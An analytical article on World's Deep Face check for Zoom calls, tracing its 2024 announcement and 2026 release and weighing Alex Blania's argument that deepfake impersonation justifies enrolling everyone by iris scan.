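# Alex Blania on deepfakes and World's Deep Face check for video calls

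## What World announced in October 2024 and what was later released

Alex Blania is the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, the San Francisco company that builds the technology behind World, an identity network with its own cryptocurrency. World wants every human to enrol once and receive a World ID, a credential on the phone that lets its holder show a website or app that a real and unique person is behind an account. Such evidence is generally called proof of personhood, though World now prefers "proof of human". In October 2024 World announced Deep Face, which uses the credential to check that the person on a video call is the person who enrolled and not a deepfake, an AI-generated or AI-altered imitation of somebody. Blania relies heavily on the threat of such impersonation when he argues for World. How far that threat supports registering every human depends partly on what Deep Face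 can do, and what people can use now differs widely from what World promised in 2024.

The project began in 2019 and was called Worldcoin until 2024. In OpenAI's *Worldcoin creating a new identity and financial network* (2023), the host of an OpenAI evening introduced Blania as a co-founder with Max Novendstern and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Axios (2024) estimated that Tools for Humanity had raised $200 million, some of it from the crypto funds of Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital. The company and the network are formally separate. The World Foundation is the network's steward, and World (2024) described the company's governance as entirely independent of the foundation. But Tools for Humanity led the development and operates the app, and its chief executive presents World's products on stage.

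People enrol in front of an Orb, a chrome sphere with cameras and sensors in its front. *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Orb, or how to design for dystopia* (2023), published in the design magazine Domus, describes an enrolment its writer watched in a New York shop in the summer of 2023. A man opened the app on his phone, showed the Orb a QR code, and put his eyes in front of the sensors while a ring of LEDs lit up. The process took about a minute. The Orb photographs the face as well as the eyes, according to the company's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. Each person should have to enrol only once.

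Software then turns the iris images into a code, and World compares that code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. This one-to-many comparison, the uniqueness check, is meant to stop anyone from getting a second World ID. World says it deletes the images afterwards by default, but it has to keep some data to compare with new applicants' codes. A report by the German news agency dpa, published by Bernama as *OpenAi Co-Founder Says Scanning Everyone's Irises Can Stop AI Fakes* (2024), described a system that splits the data and stores the pieces in different places.

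The visitor leaves with a World ID and a photograph of their face on their phone. The Orb signs the photograph cryptographically so that the phone can later tell the original from a substitute. Some visitors also receive cryptocurrency, but nobody receives a document with a name on it. Forrester noted that the Orb "is not an identity provider". The credential certifies that its holder is one human being without identifying the person.

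Deep Face relies more on the Orb's photograph than on the iris code. Three weeks before the San Francisco event, Worldcoin (2024) launched Face Auth, which compares a fresh selfie with that photograph to make sure that only the person who enrolled can use a World ID. The comparison runs entirely on the phone. This one-to-one authentication addresses a different problem from the uniqueness check, because people could sell, lend or steal a World ID that worked for whoever held the phone. At that point Worldcoin counted more than six million verified users and twelve million app downloads.

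### The San Francisco event

Altman and Blania hosted the event on 17 October 2024, and Deep Face was a small part of it. Worldcoin became World, opened its own blockchain, redesigned its app and introduced a new Orb with an Nvidia chipset, nearly five times the AI performance of the old one and 30% fewer parts. World ID 3.0 let people add details from their passport's chip, so that they could prove their age or nationality without showing the rest. In its press release, World described Deep Face in part of one sentence, under the World ID 3.0 heading, as a tool "designed to combat online fraud and enhance security in digital interactions". The press release included no list of supported apps and no release date.

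heise online's *Worldcoin is now called World and wants to help against deepfakes* reported that a beta version of Deep Face would follow "in the coming weeks". The dpa report named WhatsApp, Zoom, Microsoft's Teams and Apple's FaceTime as compatible apps, and said World planned to put its own camera interface on people's devices so that it would not need the platforms' cooperation. The cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph also listed FaceTime, WhatsApp and Zoom, but as "partnership integrations", which would have required Apple, Meta and Zoom to agree.

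The early reports also described the technology imprecisely. dpa wrote that Deep Face matches video against recordings of the eye scan, but it uses the face photograph. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024) treated Deep Face as the name of the whole identification service. Cointelegraph described software that could go into almost any app where people upload or stream video and determine whether footage of a verified person was real. That is a much larger promise than a check on a live call, because a recorded clip of a politician, for example, has no cooperative participant who can take a selfie with a phone.

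Cointelegraph is also the source of the boldest claim from that week, that World had "solved deepfakes". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Rebrands As 'World,' Unveils Next Generation Orb* reproduced the Cointelegraph text and brought the claim to a wider audience. The quotation marks suggest that somebody at World used the phrase, perhaps during the keynote, but Cointelegraph attributed it to "the company" and named no speaker. World's written statements from the same days are more modest. Besides the sentence in the press release, World posted a recap on 18 October that lists "Deep Face online fraud protection" among the new items; SmallBizTechnology's *Worldcoin rebrands as World with new Orb* (2024) quoted it in full. The company statement that Bloomberg received called Deep Face a "powerful new way to combat fraud". The "solved deepfakes" claim therefore rests on a single outlet's quotation.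 It may well be an accurate record of what someone said on stage, but World did not make the claim in any of these written statements, and there is no good reason to attribute it to Blania.

Blania's reported remarks from the event were about governments. He told Axios that officials had at first questioned why anyone would need such data, and that this had changed "quite drastically" within a year. He spoke to dpa about offering governments a form of online identification that needs only part of a person's ID data. Altman was asked whether he was selling a cure for a problem that OpenAI had helped to create. He answered that he did not see it that way, and that AI was only one of many reasons to want a way of authenticating personhood. Rich Heley, the chief device officer, talked about delivering Orbs to people's homes like pizza. According to the headline on Bernama's version of the dpa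 report, Altman said that iris scans of everyone "can stop AI fakes", but in the article he says only that verifying humans matters and that the present infrastructure is inadequate.

In October 2024, World reported 15 million users of its app, of whom seven million had verified, according to Cointelegraph. The verified users made up less than one in a thousand people worldwide, and dpa noted that Deep Face would work only for people registered with World. Enrolment was very uneven. About a third of the population of Buenos Aires had been scanned, according to dpa, and one in seven residents of Lisbon. A caller therefore had a fair chance of meeting someone who could pass the check in a few cities, but almost no chance elsewhere. World estimated that it needed a thousand times as many Orbs to meet its growth plans.

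### Two years to a release

If a beta opened in the weeks after the event, World did little to publicize it. In November 2024 the company brought World ID 3.0 to Brazil, and ID Tech's *World ID 3.0 comes to Brazil* listed "Deep Face technology powered by Face Auth" among the launch's security features. This confirms that Deep Face runs on Face Auth, but it is weak evidence that anyone in Brazil could use Deep Face on a call, since the report names no supported app and includes no account of a user trying it. In July 2025, nine months after the event, Blania said that Deep Face was rolling out. He could have been describing either a limited test or a public launch, but the events of the following spring make a limited test more likely.

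On 17 April 2026, eighteen months after the San Francisco event, Zoom announced a partnership with Tools for Humanity to build Deep Face into Zoom Meetings. According to Zoom (2026), participants complete a real-time check that they are human when they join a meeting, and earn a badge by passing it. To explain the business need, Zoom cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI-enabled fraud losses in the United States could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027.

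World held its own event that day, called Lift Off, and the Zoom integration was again one item in a long list. longform.social's *World ID expands its ‘proof of human’ vision for the AI era* (2026) lists a new version of the World ID protocol, a separate World ID app, editions for businesses and for AI agents, and a new verification tool called Selfie Check. In its press release on Business Wire, World also announced plans to supply proof of human to Human Principal, a forthcoming service for AI agents that act on a person's behalf. Together, the two would let an online service cap the agent traffic from any one person. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) was cooler, describing much of the announcement as a bundle of ideas World had introduced before, from a company that "has struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up".

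The Zoom beta opened in May, nineteen months after World had promised a beta within weeks. It was the first tied to a specific platform and class of customer. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* reported that the general version would come through Zoom's app marketplace later in the year. It also reported that Zoom intended the check for meetings where a mistake about who is present would have serious consequences, such as financial approvals, medical consultations, and executive decisions.

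Deep Face became generally available on 18 October 2026, two years and a day after it was first announced. Blania presented it at Money20/20, a payments industry conference in Las Vegas, as World ID for Zoom, a product for enterprises that use Zoom. As in 2024 and in April, Deep Face was part of a larger package. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), which gives the date as 19 October, describes the main product as a suite for banks that combines the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit, World's tool for interactions that involve AI agents. bobsguide's *World Tackles AI Impersonation in Banking with World ID Launch at Money20/20* (2026) lists uses from retail banking to corporate treasury. Tools for Humanity also joined Zoom's exchange programme for independent software vendors. Sandro Herbig, the company's president, described the suite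 to the press as a layer of trust across a bank's internal and customer-facing systems.

The coverage repeated some of the certainty of the 2024 announcement. TechRadar's headline, *Zoom can now tell you for sure that the person you're speaking to is not a deepfake* (Hale, 2026), overstates what a matching test can show. Trade reporting was more exact. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a combination of liveness checks, which test whether a camera is seeing a living person, cryptographic credentials, and verification of AI agents, each of which can fail in a different way.

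Of the apps named in 2024, only Zoom has a released product, and it is for enterprise customers. The integrations reported in April and May 2026 were with Zoom, DocuSign, Shopify, Okta and the investment firm VanEck. WhatsApp, FaceTime and Teams were not among them, nor were they in the suite that Blania took to Las Vegas. If dpa was right about the camera interface, World did not need permission from Meta, Apple or Microsoft, so a refusal by one of them would not explain their apps' absence. World released the Zoom version through Zoom's marketplace under a formal partnership, which is closer to what Cointelegraph had described.

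The buyer has also changed. Families talk on FaceTime and WhatsApp, where a check is of little use until a large share of the public has visited an Orb. A bank that wants to verify its own treasurer on a Zoom call needs only the treasurer and perhaps a few hundred colleagues to enrol, and it can ask them to do so.

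## Blania's argument from deepfakes to proof of personhood

A bank that enrols a few hundred colleagues for Zoom calls has no obvious use for a register of all humanity. Blania thinks the calls and the register belong together. He has made the case in pieces, across interviews from 2024 to 2026, and it amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can pass for people online, and institutions that once dismissed the problem now take it seriously.
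2. The imitations include particular people, such as a chief executive on a video call, so human contact online needs a new basis for trust.
3. Live video fakes will soon be cheap, convincing and available to anyone.
4. Neither online behaviour nor government ID can separate humans from AI worldwide, which leaves biometrics.
5. A worldwide system has to limit each person to one credential, and irises make that possible at a scale where faces do not.

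Conclusion: everyone will eventually need to enrol at an Orb, or at a device much like it.

In October 2024, Blania said that officials were now inviting World into discussions, and Axios' *A new World from Altman* (2024) mentions partnerships with Taiwan and Malaysia. Governments that sign such deals want digital identity, but they may not be particularly worried about faked video calls. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Blania argued at one of its summits in 2025 that biometrics had become critical because AI was getting so good at solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots.

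Blania first applied the argument to calls in July 2025, in *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025), an interview with the crypto podcast Bankless. He said that human interaction on the internet "will require a new version of trust". His example was a finance chief who gets a Zoom call apparently from the chief executive, wires money, and then learns that the caller was a deepfake. He named Deep Face as World's answer.

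He went further in April 2026 on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture firm that backs his company. He said video calls would become a problem first for very high-value users, such as people who manage a fund. He credited the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz with raising the issue and prompting World to build a product. Horowitz imagined an impostor with his face asking a colleague to wire $400 million. Blania replied that this was "still slightly hypothetical", because the fakes were not fully real-time, but that within a year they would be photorealistic and a commodity. The wording is approximate because it comes from a machine transcript, StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* (2026). That transcript has people getting "used to being bots", while a second one, Glasp's *How AI and Deepfakes Demand New Internet Identity Solutions*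 (2026), has "accused of being bots".

Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that Blania missed World's own launch event two weeks later because he was in hospital. By October he was at Money20/20, selling to the high-value users he had described. FinWave Japan lists trades, customer requests and video calls among the things the banking suite should protect, and repeats the loss forecast that Zoom had cited in the spring. That forecast covers all AI-enabled fraud, so a bank cannot use it to estimate the likely cost of faked video calls.

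### Recorded fakes and live ones

Blania did not name a company when he talked about scammed finance chiefs, but the best-known fraud of this type hit Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting after joining a video conference in which everyone else, including the finance chief and several colleagues, was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

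Hong Kong police described the fraud in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The officer who briefed reporters believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, using existing videos and AI-generated voices. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting without any real conversation.

On that account, Arup lost the money to a recording, which one unscripted question might have exposed. Deep Face would probably have exposed it too, had Arup required the check, because the fraudsters could not have used a recording to take a selfie on the finance chief's phone. But the case is not evidence that a fraudster can hold a live conversation using somebody else's face.

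Blania's phrase "slightly hypothetical" fits the Arup case well. It fits less well with his remarks in July 2025, when he spoke of scammed finance chiefs as a regular item in the news. He also used the phrase only two weeks before World and Zoom announced a product against live impersonation. The timing can reasonably be defended, because if the fakes will take one more year and the Orbs several, a company that waits for the fakes will be late.

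Researchers were less hesitant than Blania to treat live deepfakes as a present problem. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that his company, GetReal, began by analysing files and moved into live streams after it saw people impersonating others in real time on Zoom and Teams. Farid sells a product that detects such attacks, and he gives no count of them. Still, what he describes his company encountering strongly suggests that live fakes were already more than hypothetical.

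Siwei Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, wrote at the end of 2025 that deepfakes could already reliably fool non-experts on low-resolution video calls. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) forecast that fraudsters would synthesize entire call participants live during 2026. The article's figures do not measure deepfakes on live calls. One is an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the total number of deepfakes online grew from 500,000 in 2023 to eight million in 2025. That is a fourfold rise each year, or 300% annual growth, not the "nearing 900%" that the article also gives.

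Live impersonation happens, but nobody cited here has a good estimate of how often. The deadline for Blania's prediction that the technology will become a commodity is April 2027. Voice fraud looks like the more established problem. Lyu mentions large retailers that report more than a thousand AI-generated scam calls a day. Someone who targeted Farid used a clone of his voice on the telephone, which a check of faces on Zoom would not have caught.

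### Webs of trust and government ID

When Blania and his colleagues started the company, many people interested in the problem favoured a web of trust. This approach assumes that somebody who has owned accounts for years, posts regularly and contributes code on GitHub is probably human. If such people also vouch for others they know in the real world, the connections form a graph, and a newcomer gains credibility from their place in it. Blania says the team rejected this almost at once, on the assumption that AI would eventually be able to do anything purely digital. An AI agent can keep a GitHub account for years and vouch for other agents.

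This is a good objection to an open network of strangers, and it has held up over time. It is weaker among people who have met. The treasurer's colleagues do not rely on an old GitHub account to conclude that the treasurer is human, and an agent cannot join their circle by collecting endorsements.

Blania rejects government ID partly because he does not want governments to control who can speak online. He thinks an ID system that preserves anonymity is possible but very hard to build. He also raised the problem of coverage, telling the a16z hosts that Singapore has excellent infrastructure but most of Meta's three billion users live elsewhere. In Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*, an interview from the Worldcoin years, he conceded that one could probably rely on some governments but said most countries lack a good identity system.

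World accepts some government documents. A person can get a form of World ID with a passport that contains a chip, and Blania told Bankless this was the most promising alternative to the Orb. He has also said that hardly any platform chose to use it, which he attributed to the stigma of government ID.

These arguments concern Reddit and X, where people want to speak without giving their names. They hardly apply to the bank, because an employer already knows its treasurer's legal name, probably has a copy of the passport on file, and wants the person on the call to be identifiable.

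### Why faces fail at scale

Blania's case for the iris rests on the number of comparisons. Authentication needs only one. Face ID on an iPhone, for example, stores a numerical summary of the owner's face, makes a new one at each attempt, and unlocks the phone if the two are close enough. In a uniqueness check, every person already enrolled is another chance of a mistake. The expected number of false matches for a newcomer is

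number of people enrolled × false match rate.

If a hypothetical face system wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, it could be excellent for one job and useless for another.

| Compared with | Expected false matches for one person |
|---|---|
| One stored photograph | 0.000001 |
| 300 colleagues | 0.0003 |
| 18 million people, World's verified users in April 2026 | 18 |
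| 8 billion people | 8,000 |

With 18 million people enrolled, the system would falsely match an honest newcomer to about 18 of them, so it would turn away nearly every newcomer. World could demand a closer match, but then it would miss more of the people coming back for a second credential. With all of humanity enrolled, a system would need a false match rate of about one in 800 billion to keep the expected number of false matches per newcomer at 0.01.

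Blania told the a16z hosts that faces "hit a wall" after tens of millions of users. If the wall is the point where a newcomer can expect one false match, he is assuming a false-match rate of one in tens of millions, much lower than the rate in the table. He also wrongly called the problem exponential. False matches per newcomer rise in proportion to enrolment, and the number of possible pairs rises with its square, so 18 million people form about 162 trillion pairs. His conclusion still holds despite this error. He made the same point to Blockworks, saying that it is hard to look exactly like one given person but "really easy for me to look like an arbitrary human being".

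World nevertheless offers a weaker check based on faces. In April 2026, Blania said it could limit a person to perhaps ten or twenty accounts when they might otherwise have a hundred. He expects deepfakes to break it eventually.

The table is also awkward for Blania's argument, because face recognition is far more accurate than needed for a single comparison, which is all that a video call requires. A company with 300 employees could even use faces to check that nobody had enrolled twice. The false match rate measures only accidental resemblance, so it doesn't cover deepfakes, which are made to resemble their targets. But an iris register doesn't help against deepfakes either. Stopping them requires making sure that the camera is seeing a living person.

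### From a faked call to a register of everyone

Someone who gets a suspicious call wants to know whether the caller is the person they know, which is a question of authentication. Blania explains why uniqueness matters with an example from X, where one human may be running hundreds of thousands of AI accounts. Limiting each person to one credential would severely restrict that operator, but it would not stop a fraudster from posing as the treasurer, because he needs only the treasurer's face, however many World IDs he holds.

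Blania told Bankless that proof of human would not be enough by itself, and that people would also have to prove things about themselves, such as that the face on a Zoom call matches the signed image on their phone. He defines proof of human as meaning that each person has one account, or a limited number, and that the same person stays in control of it.

The strongest argument for combining authentication with proof of personhood concerns calls between strangers, such as when a bank takes a video call from a new client or a company interviews an applicant whom nobody there has met. Authentication can then show only that the caller is the person who enrolled, which is less useful if that person can easily enrol again. A fraudster who can get new credentials will use one for each victim and then discard it. If he can only ever have one, a service that catches him can ban him permanently, and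 he cannot run a hundred AI callers at once. With a common register, companies also wouldn't have to recognise each other's staff passes.

Blania can add that a comparison is only as reliable as the original photograph. If people could enrol from home with a phone, somebody might enrol a deepfake of the treasurer and then match it on every call. The Orb takes the photograph in person and uses sensors in several wavelengths that are meant to detect a screen.

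This last argument is sound, but it only supports careful enrolment. An employer can get a reliable picture of its treasurer by taking a photograph at the front desk, without comparing the treasurer with 18 million other people. The argument about strangers is stronger, but a World ID carries no name, so the bank still has to find out by other means whether a new client is a director of the firm he claims to represent.

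People who know each other can guard against deepfakes without a register. Farid and his wife have a code word for emergencies, and he advises anyone who gets an alarming call from a relative to hang up and call back. A lawyer on a sensitive case who heard from the clone of Farid's voice grew suspicious and phoned the real Farid, and they agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. These habits work only if people remember them under pressure, which the Arup employee might not have done. A company could require employees to call back before making large payments.

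Farid also thinks software has a better chance against live fakes than against files, because a fraudster on a call has to produce the fake in real time and five seconds of video contain hundreds of frames. Lyu is less optimistic about detection and expects live synthesis to make evasion easier. He wants cryptographic signatures on media along with better forensic tools. He largely agrees with Blania that human judgement is weak, but signing a video does not require a list of all humans.

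Even a service that needs proof of personhood may not need World's version. *On AI & personhood credentials* presents a research paper on digital credentials that show a user is a real person without revealing who, and states that such a system "does not need to be global or biometrics-based". It appeared on the website of a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Blania's own investor. The statement does not rule out an Orb, but it contradicts the idea that the threat from AI makes one inevitable.

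The faked call is therefore a much stronger argument for Deep Face than for the register behind it. Fund managers and banks, the customers Blania wants first, have the most to lose from a fake but the least need of a worldwide uniqueness check for calls among colleagues. Fear of deepfakes also does not seem to be the main reason people have joined the register so far. In July 2025, when 14 million people had been verified, Blania estimated that more than half had come for the cryptocurrency.

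For a call between colleagues, the security of the check depends on the original photograph and the live picture that the phone compares with it. Blania told the a16z hosts that the Orb had the photograph "handled" but the live picture was much harder to trust, especially on old Android phones.

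## How Deep Face checks a person on a call

Deep Face compares three pictures of a face: the photograph the Orb took at enrolment, a selfie from the phone, and a frame of the video that others on the call see. It does not compare irises. WorldDAO's *World ID*, a copy of an older Worldcoin white paper, explains that authenticating by iris requires returning to an Orb. Press accounts often confuse the face check with the iris scan. The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026) says Deep Face compares live video with an "iris-scanned biometric profile". The headline of Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) continues "Before Your Next Zoom Call", although employees need the eye scan only once, to enrol.

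### From the Orb to the badge

The Orb takes its photograph with a camera that World designed. Its sensors detect visible and infrared light, and software inside the device tests whether a living person is in front of it. Dock's *Inside World ID*, notes on a talk about the system, describes the Orb as a "trusted camera" that signs its outputs. A device signs a photograph by using a secret key to compute a string of digits from the image data. The string matches only that exact image, so the app can reject an altered or substituted one.

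The Orb then sends the signed face image to the person's phone, which keeps an encrypted copy, according to Tools for Humanity. World calls this arrangement Personal Custody. Tools for Humanity told Forrester that neither it nor World ever has access to the images. The white paper described a plan to send an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a face, but the version that Worldcoin launched in September 2024 stores a high-resolution image. An image is more useful in the long run because a newer version of the app can calculate a new embedding from it.

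To verify for a call, the person opens World's app and takes a selfie, and Face Auth compares it with the Orb's photograph on the phone. The other people on the call can't see the selfie, so World uses Zoom's Realtime Media Streams, which supplies other software with live video and audio from a meeting, to link the phone to the video. The app takes a frame of the caller's video from the stream and compares that too. Zoom says the confirmation happens on the person's device, and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive personal data. Zoom already carries the video, so only the selfie and the Orb's photograph stay private.

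The selfie is the main defence against deepfakes. A good deepfake of a finance chief will match her Orb photograph, so an app that compared only the video with the photograph would let it through. The video frame stops an enrolled person from passing the check on the phone while showing somebody else's face on the call. All three pictures have to match, according to The Next Web. Zoom did not say in its announcement how close the match has to be.

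If the check succeeds, a "Verified Human" badge appears on the person's video tile and profile, visible to everyone on the call whether or not they use World. Torpey, citing World's support page, reports that one check keeps the badge active on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. In April Zoom had described people verifying when they join, which could easily be read as meaning every meeting.

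Hosts can also turn on a Deep Face waiting room, which keeps participants out of the meeting until they verify. During a call, participants can request a check of anyone present. World piloted such requests in July 2025, before the Zoom partnership. Biometric Update's *World’s latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny Orb* describes a small program inside World's app that let anyone send a Deep Face request, though only someone with an Orb-verified World ID could answer it. Blania was probably referring to this pilot when he said that month that Deep Face was rolling out.

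### Searching the video for fakes

Zoom's marketplace offers tools from Pindrop, Reality Defender and Resemble AI that search video frames for signs of AI manipulation. World and Zoom argue that frame-by-frame detection is increasingly unreliable because video generators are improving quickly. Detectors rely on flaws that the generators leave, and better generators leave fewer of them. At World's April event, product manager Tawanda Mahere said that Deep Face provides a "hardware-backed root of trust", according to Biometric Update. This means the check starts from a photograph signed by a known device and doesn't depend on whether the video looks real.

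World sells verification as the alternative to deepfake detection, but its partner Zoom is less categorical. Zoom also has its own deepfake detection, and in its announcement it calls for both methods, one to verify the people present and the other to detect anything synthetic. A detector can also check callers who have never been to an Orb.

The two methods are also more alike than Mahere's contrast makes them seem. The phone still has to check whether its camera is filming a living person, which means looking for signs of a fake. Deep Face moves this search from a compressed video stream to a device that can gather better evidence. This helps, but the check will also get harder as generators improve.

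### Four callers

Suppose four people call a treasurer on Zoom about a large payment: the finance chief, an impostor using a deepfake of her face, a stranger using her name, and a colleague who has never enrolled. The table shows what should happen if the phone's camera is trustworthy. The impostor has two rows because he could try the check with his own World ID or with the finance chief's phone.

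| Caller | Selfie and Orb photograph | Video frame | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief, enrolled | Match | Matches both | Yes |
| Impostor with her synthetic face and his own World ID | Match | Matches neither | No |
| Impostor with her synthetic face and her phone | No match | Matches only the Orb photograph | No |
| Enrolled stranger showing his own face under her name | Match | Matches both | Yes |
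| Honest colleague who never enrolled | No photograph to compare | No comparison | No |

When the finance chief calls, the treasurer can infer from the badge that a living person with this face enrolled at an Orb and recently passed the check. The treasurer also recognises her, which together with the badge is good evidence that she is on the call, but the treasurer knows her name from memory and not from the badge.

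The impostor gets no badge, however good his fake looks on Zoom. To get one, he would need a device with the World ID of the woman he is impersonating, as well as her face, and he would have to pass the selfie check. The fraudsters in the Arup case faced no comparable check. But the missing badge protects the treasurer only if the treasurer expects one and stops when it isn't there.

The enrolled stranger passes the check with his real face, because he is human and matches his own enrolment. He gets a badge while the tile shows the finance chief's name. A treasurer who knows her will immediately see that he is someone else, but a new supplier or a junior employee in another country might see the badge and assume that World has checked the name too.

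The available documentation ties the badge to an account, not a name. Zoom describes an attestation that a participant "is a human and matches their enrollment", and its announcement doesn't mention checking the name on the tile. Torpey reports that World's support page attaches the badge to a Zoom account. The Orb enrols a face, although Biometric Update's description of the beta, in which a participant matches "the enrolled identity", could suggest a name.

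A bank can close much of this gap for its own staff by issuing their Zoom accounts and controlling the names on them, but it can't do that for outside callers. Blania described a planned check for Tinder that would compare people with their profile pictures. That suits a dating app, where pictures are a large part of what people claim about themselves. On a business call, the important claim is usually a name and a job.

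The colleague who never enrolled also gets no badge, so how much a missing badge should worry the treasurer depends on how many honest callers have one. In April 2026, Axios reported 17.9 million verified people, or roughly one in 450 worldwide. More than 99% of honest callers picked at random would have no badge, so the treasurer could learn almost nothing from a missing one.

A missing badge can be stronger evidence inside a company. If 98% of the staff have a current badge and impostors never get one, an impostor is 50 times as likely as an honest colleague to appear without it. Impostors are rare, so the caller may still be honest, but the treasurer has a good reason to check further. If the waiting room is on, an honest colleague without a badge can't join until they enrol, and neither can an honest client who has never used an Orb.

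### How far to trust the phone

The white paper warns that there is no absolute assurance that a phone is running the right code or that its camera input is genuine, and concludes that face authentication should be reserved for "applications with lower stakes". The paper predates Face Auth, and World's developers may have strengthened face authentication since. Even so, Zoom now offers the check for financial approvals and healthcare consultations, which are not low-stakes uses.

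The white paper mentions zero-knowledge machine learning as a possible improvement. It would let a phone prove that it had run the agreed matching program without revealing the face. The proof would not by itself show that the picture was genuine, because the program can run correctly on a false picture.

Blania also has doubts about old Android phones, though he was willing to place a "meaningful amount of trust" in a new iPhone. In StationLM's transcript, he adds that people without a new enough phone would probably have to return to an Orb, perhaps a couple of times a year. For months between visits, the only evidence would be a selfie from a phone he doesn't trust. Zoom's announcement sets no minimum standard for phones. An employer can solve the problem by giving its staff recent phones, but it has less influence over which phones its clients use.

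Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, was more pessimistic about faces in general. In TechRadar's *‘The face thing is probably going to break’*, he explained why Apple's Face ID isn't enough for World's purposes. He called it "really good for authentication, but not for verification", meaning the original enrolment, and said that a determined attacker could break it with AI or a mask. When Blania predicted that deepfakes will break a face check, he was talking about Face Check, World's weaker sign-up by phone. Neither man was predicting that Deep Face would fail, but Sada's reason raises a doubt about it, because Deep Face also relies on a phone to tell a real face from a fake one.

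World's best reply is that Deep Face is much harder to fool than enrolment by phone. An attacker who enrols by phone can use AI to invent as many new faces as he likes. To pass Deep Face as the finance chief, he has to imitate her on a device that holds her World ID, and he can't replace the signed photograph with one of his own. This is difficult if the device also has hardware that protects the camera and the matching software.

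This is a good reply for recent phones but not for old ones, because a signature on the Orb's photograph doesn't show that the selfie is real. Blania describes the Orb as the fallback if ordinary phones become untrustworthy. Torpey reports that some financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. A firm could perhaps use the same machines to check somebody again before a very large transfer, though an executive calling from a hotel would still have only the phone.

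The badge also becomes less informative over time. On the longest setting, an employee could verify once and display the badge for a month, or about 160 hours of work. If someone else got into the account during that month, the badge would apparently remain. Employers still have a reason to choose a long setting, because it means fewer selfies and fewer honest colleagues with lapsed badges.

Before approving a payment, the treasurer can ask for a new check during the call, which reduces the gap to minutes. World may eventually offer a more continuous check. In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*, World says that session management in the new World ID lets a service confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction. Zoom's announcement does not list this among Deep Face's features.

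### Evidence that it works

The best-documented public test is the demonstration at World's event in April 2026. Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder, appeared with the verification icon in the corner of his window. The audience also saw a live deepfake of Blania, and then the real Blania completed the selfie check from his hospital bed. So an enrolled person could pass the check remotely. But World arranged both the fake and the real call, and Biometric Update's account does not mention anyone trying to pass the check with the deepfake.

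A buyer would want to know how often Deep Face rejects honest employees and how often it accepts impostors who attack it with current tools on a range of phones. None of the announcements or reports cited here gives either figure or describes an independent test. At the April event, Sada said people had used their World ID credentials 150 million times, but that count includes every use of World ID and doesn't measure accuracy.

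Because three pictures have to agree, even a low error rate could lead to frequent rejections. If the app made three separate comparisons and each wrongly rejected an honest person 1% of the time, up to 3% of attempts would fail. In a company where 300 people verify every day, that is as many as nine failures a day. Most people would presumably pass on a second try, but if colleagues often appear without a badge for innocent reasons, the treasurer will learn to ignore a missing badge.

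World's initial design partners, which include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds, could eventually supply some of the missing figures. Not all of them would be impartial, though. Torpey notes that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have both bought World's cryptocurrency.

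## Objections to Deep Face and World's replies

Bain Capital's crypto arm bought WLD, World's cryptocurrency, in a $135 million sale in May 2025, and joined a $52.5 million sale that Pantera led in July 2026. According to Torpey, the coin trades about 95% below its peak. Anyone who holds it would benefit from news that financial firms use World ID. Bain and Pantera's trials are therefore weak evidence that a firm with no stake in World would choose Deep Face, although investors often try out the products of companies they back, and a bad security product would hurt Bain and Pantera too.

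World named no bank as a customer when Blania presented the banking suite in October 2026. The crypto news site The Block, which Torpey cites, wrote that partners were exploring the technology. Some banks may prefer not to advertise their security suppliers, so a bank could have signed up without being named.

### Altman's two companies

Altman co-founded World and leads OpenAI, whose tools make synthetic video. Axios' *AI+* (2024) reported that at the San Francisco event he denied "creating a problem over here and solving it over there" and said AI was only one of many reasons to authenticate personhood.

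His critics gained a better example in September 2025, when OpenAI launched the video app Sora 2 and its feed quickly filled with realistic fakes of Altman. Torpey's version of the charge, from October 2026, is that Altman is on both sides of the problem, because OpenAI makes videos easier to fake while World sells people proof that they are real.

Altman is right that the problem doesn't depend on OpenAI, since the Arup fraud happened twenty months before Sora 2. But his answer doesn't change the fact that better video generators from one of his companies make the other's product easier to sell. This conflict of interest is a good reason to treat World's forecasts about deepfakes as a seller's forecasts and to want outside tests of Deep Face, though it isn't evidence that the check fails.

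Speaking to Fortune, Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity pointed to the project's open-source code and said users realise that their photos need never reach Altman or World's staff. This addresses concerns about who can see users' data, but not concerns about motives.

### Eighteen million people

The latest count is still 17.9 million people, from April 2026. About 1.1 million of them were in North America, according to Axios. Even if they all lived in the United States and Canada, they would be roughly one in 350 people there.

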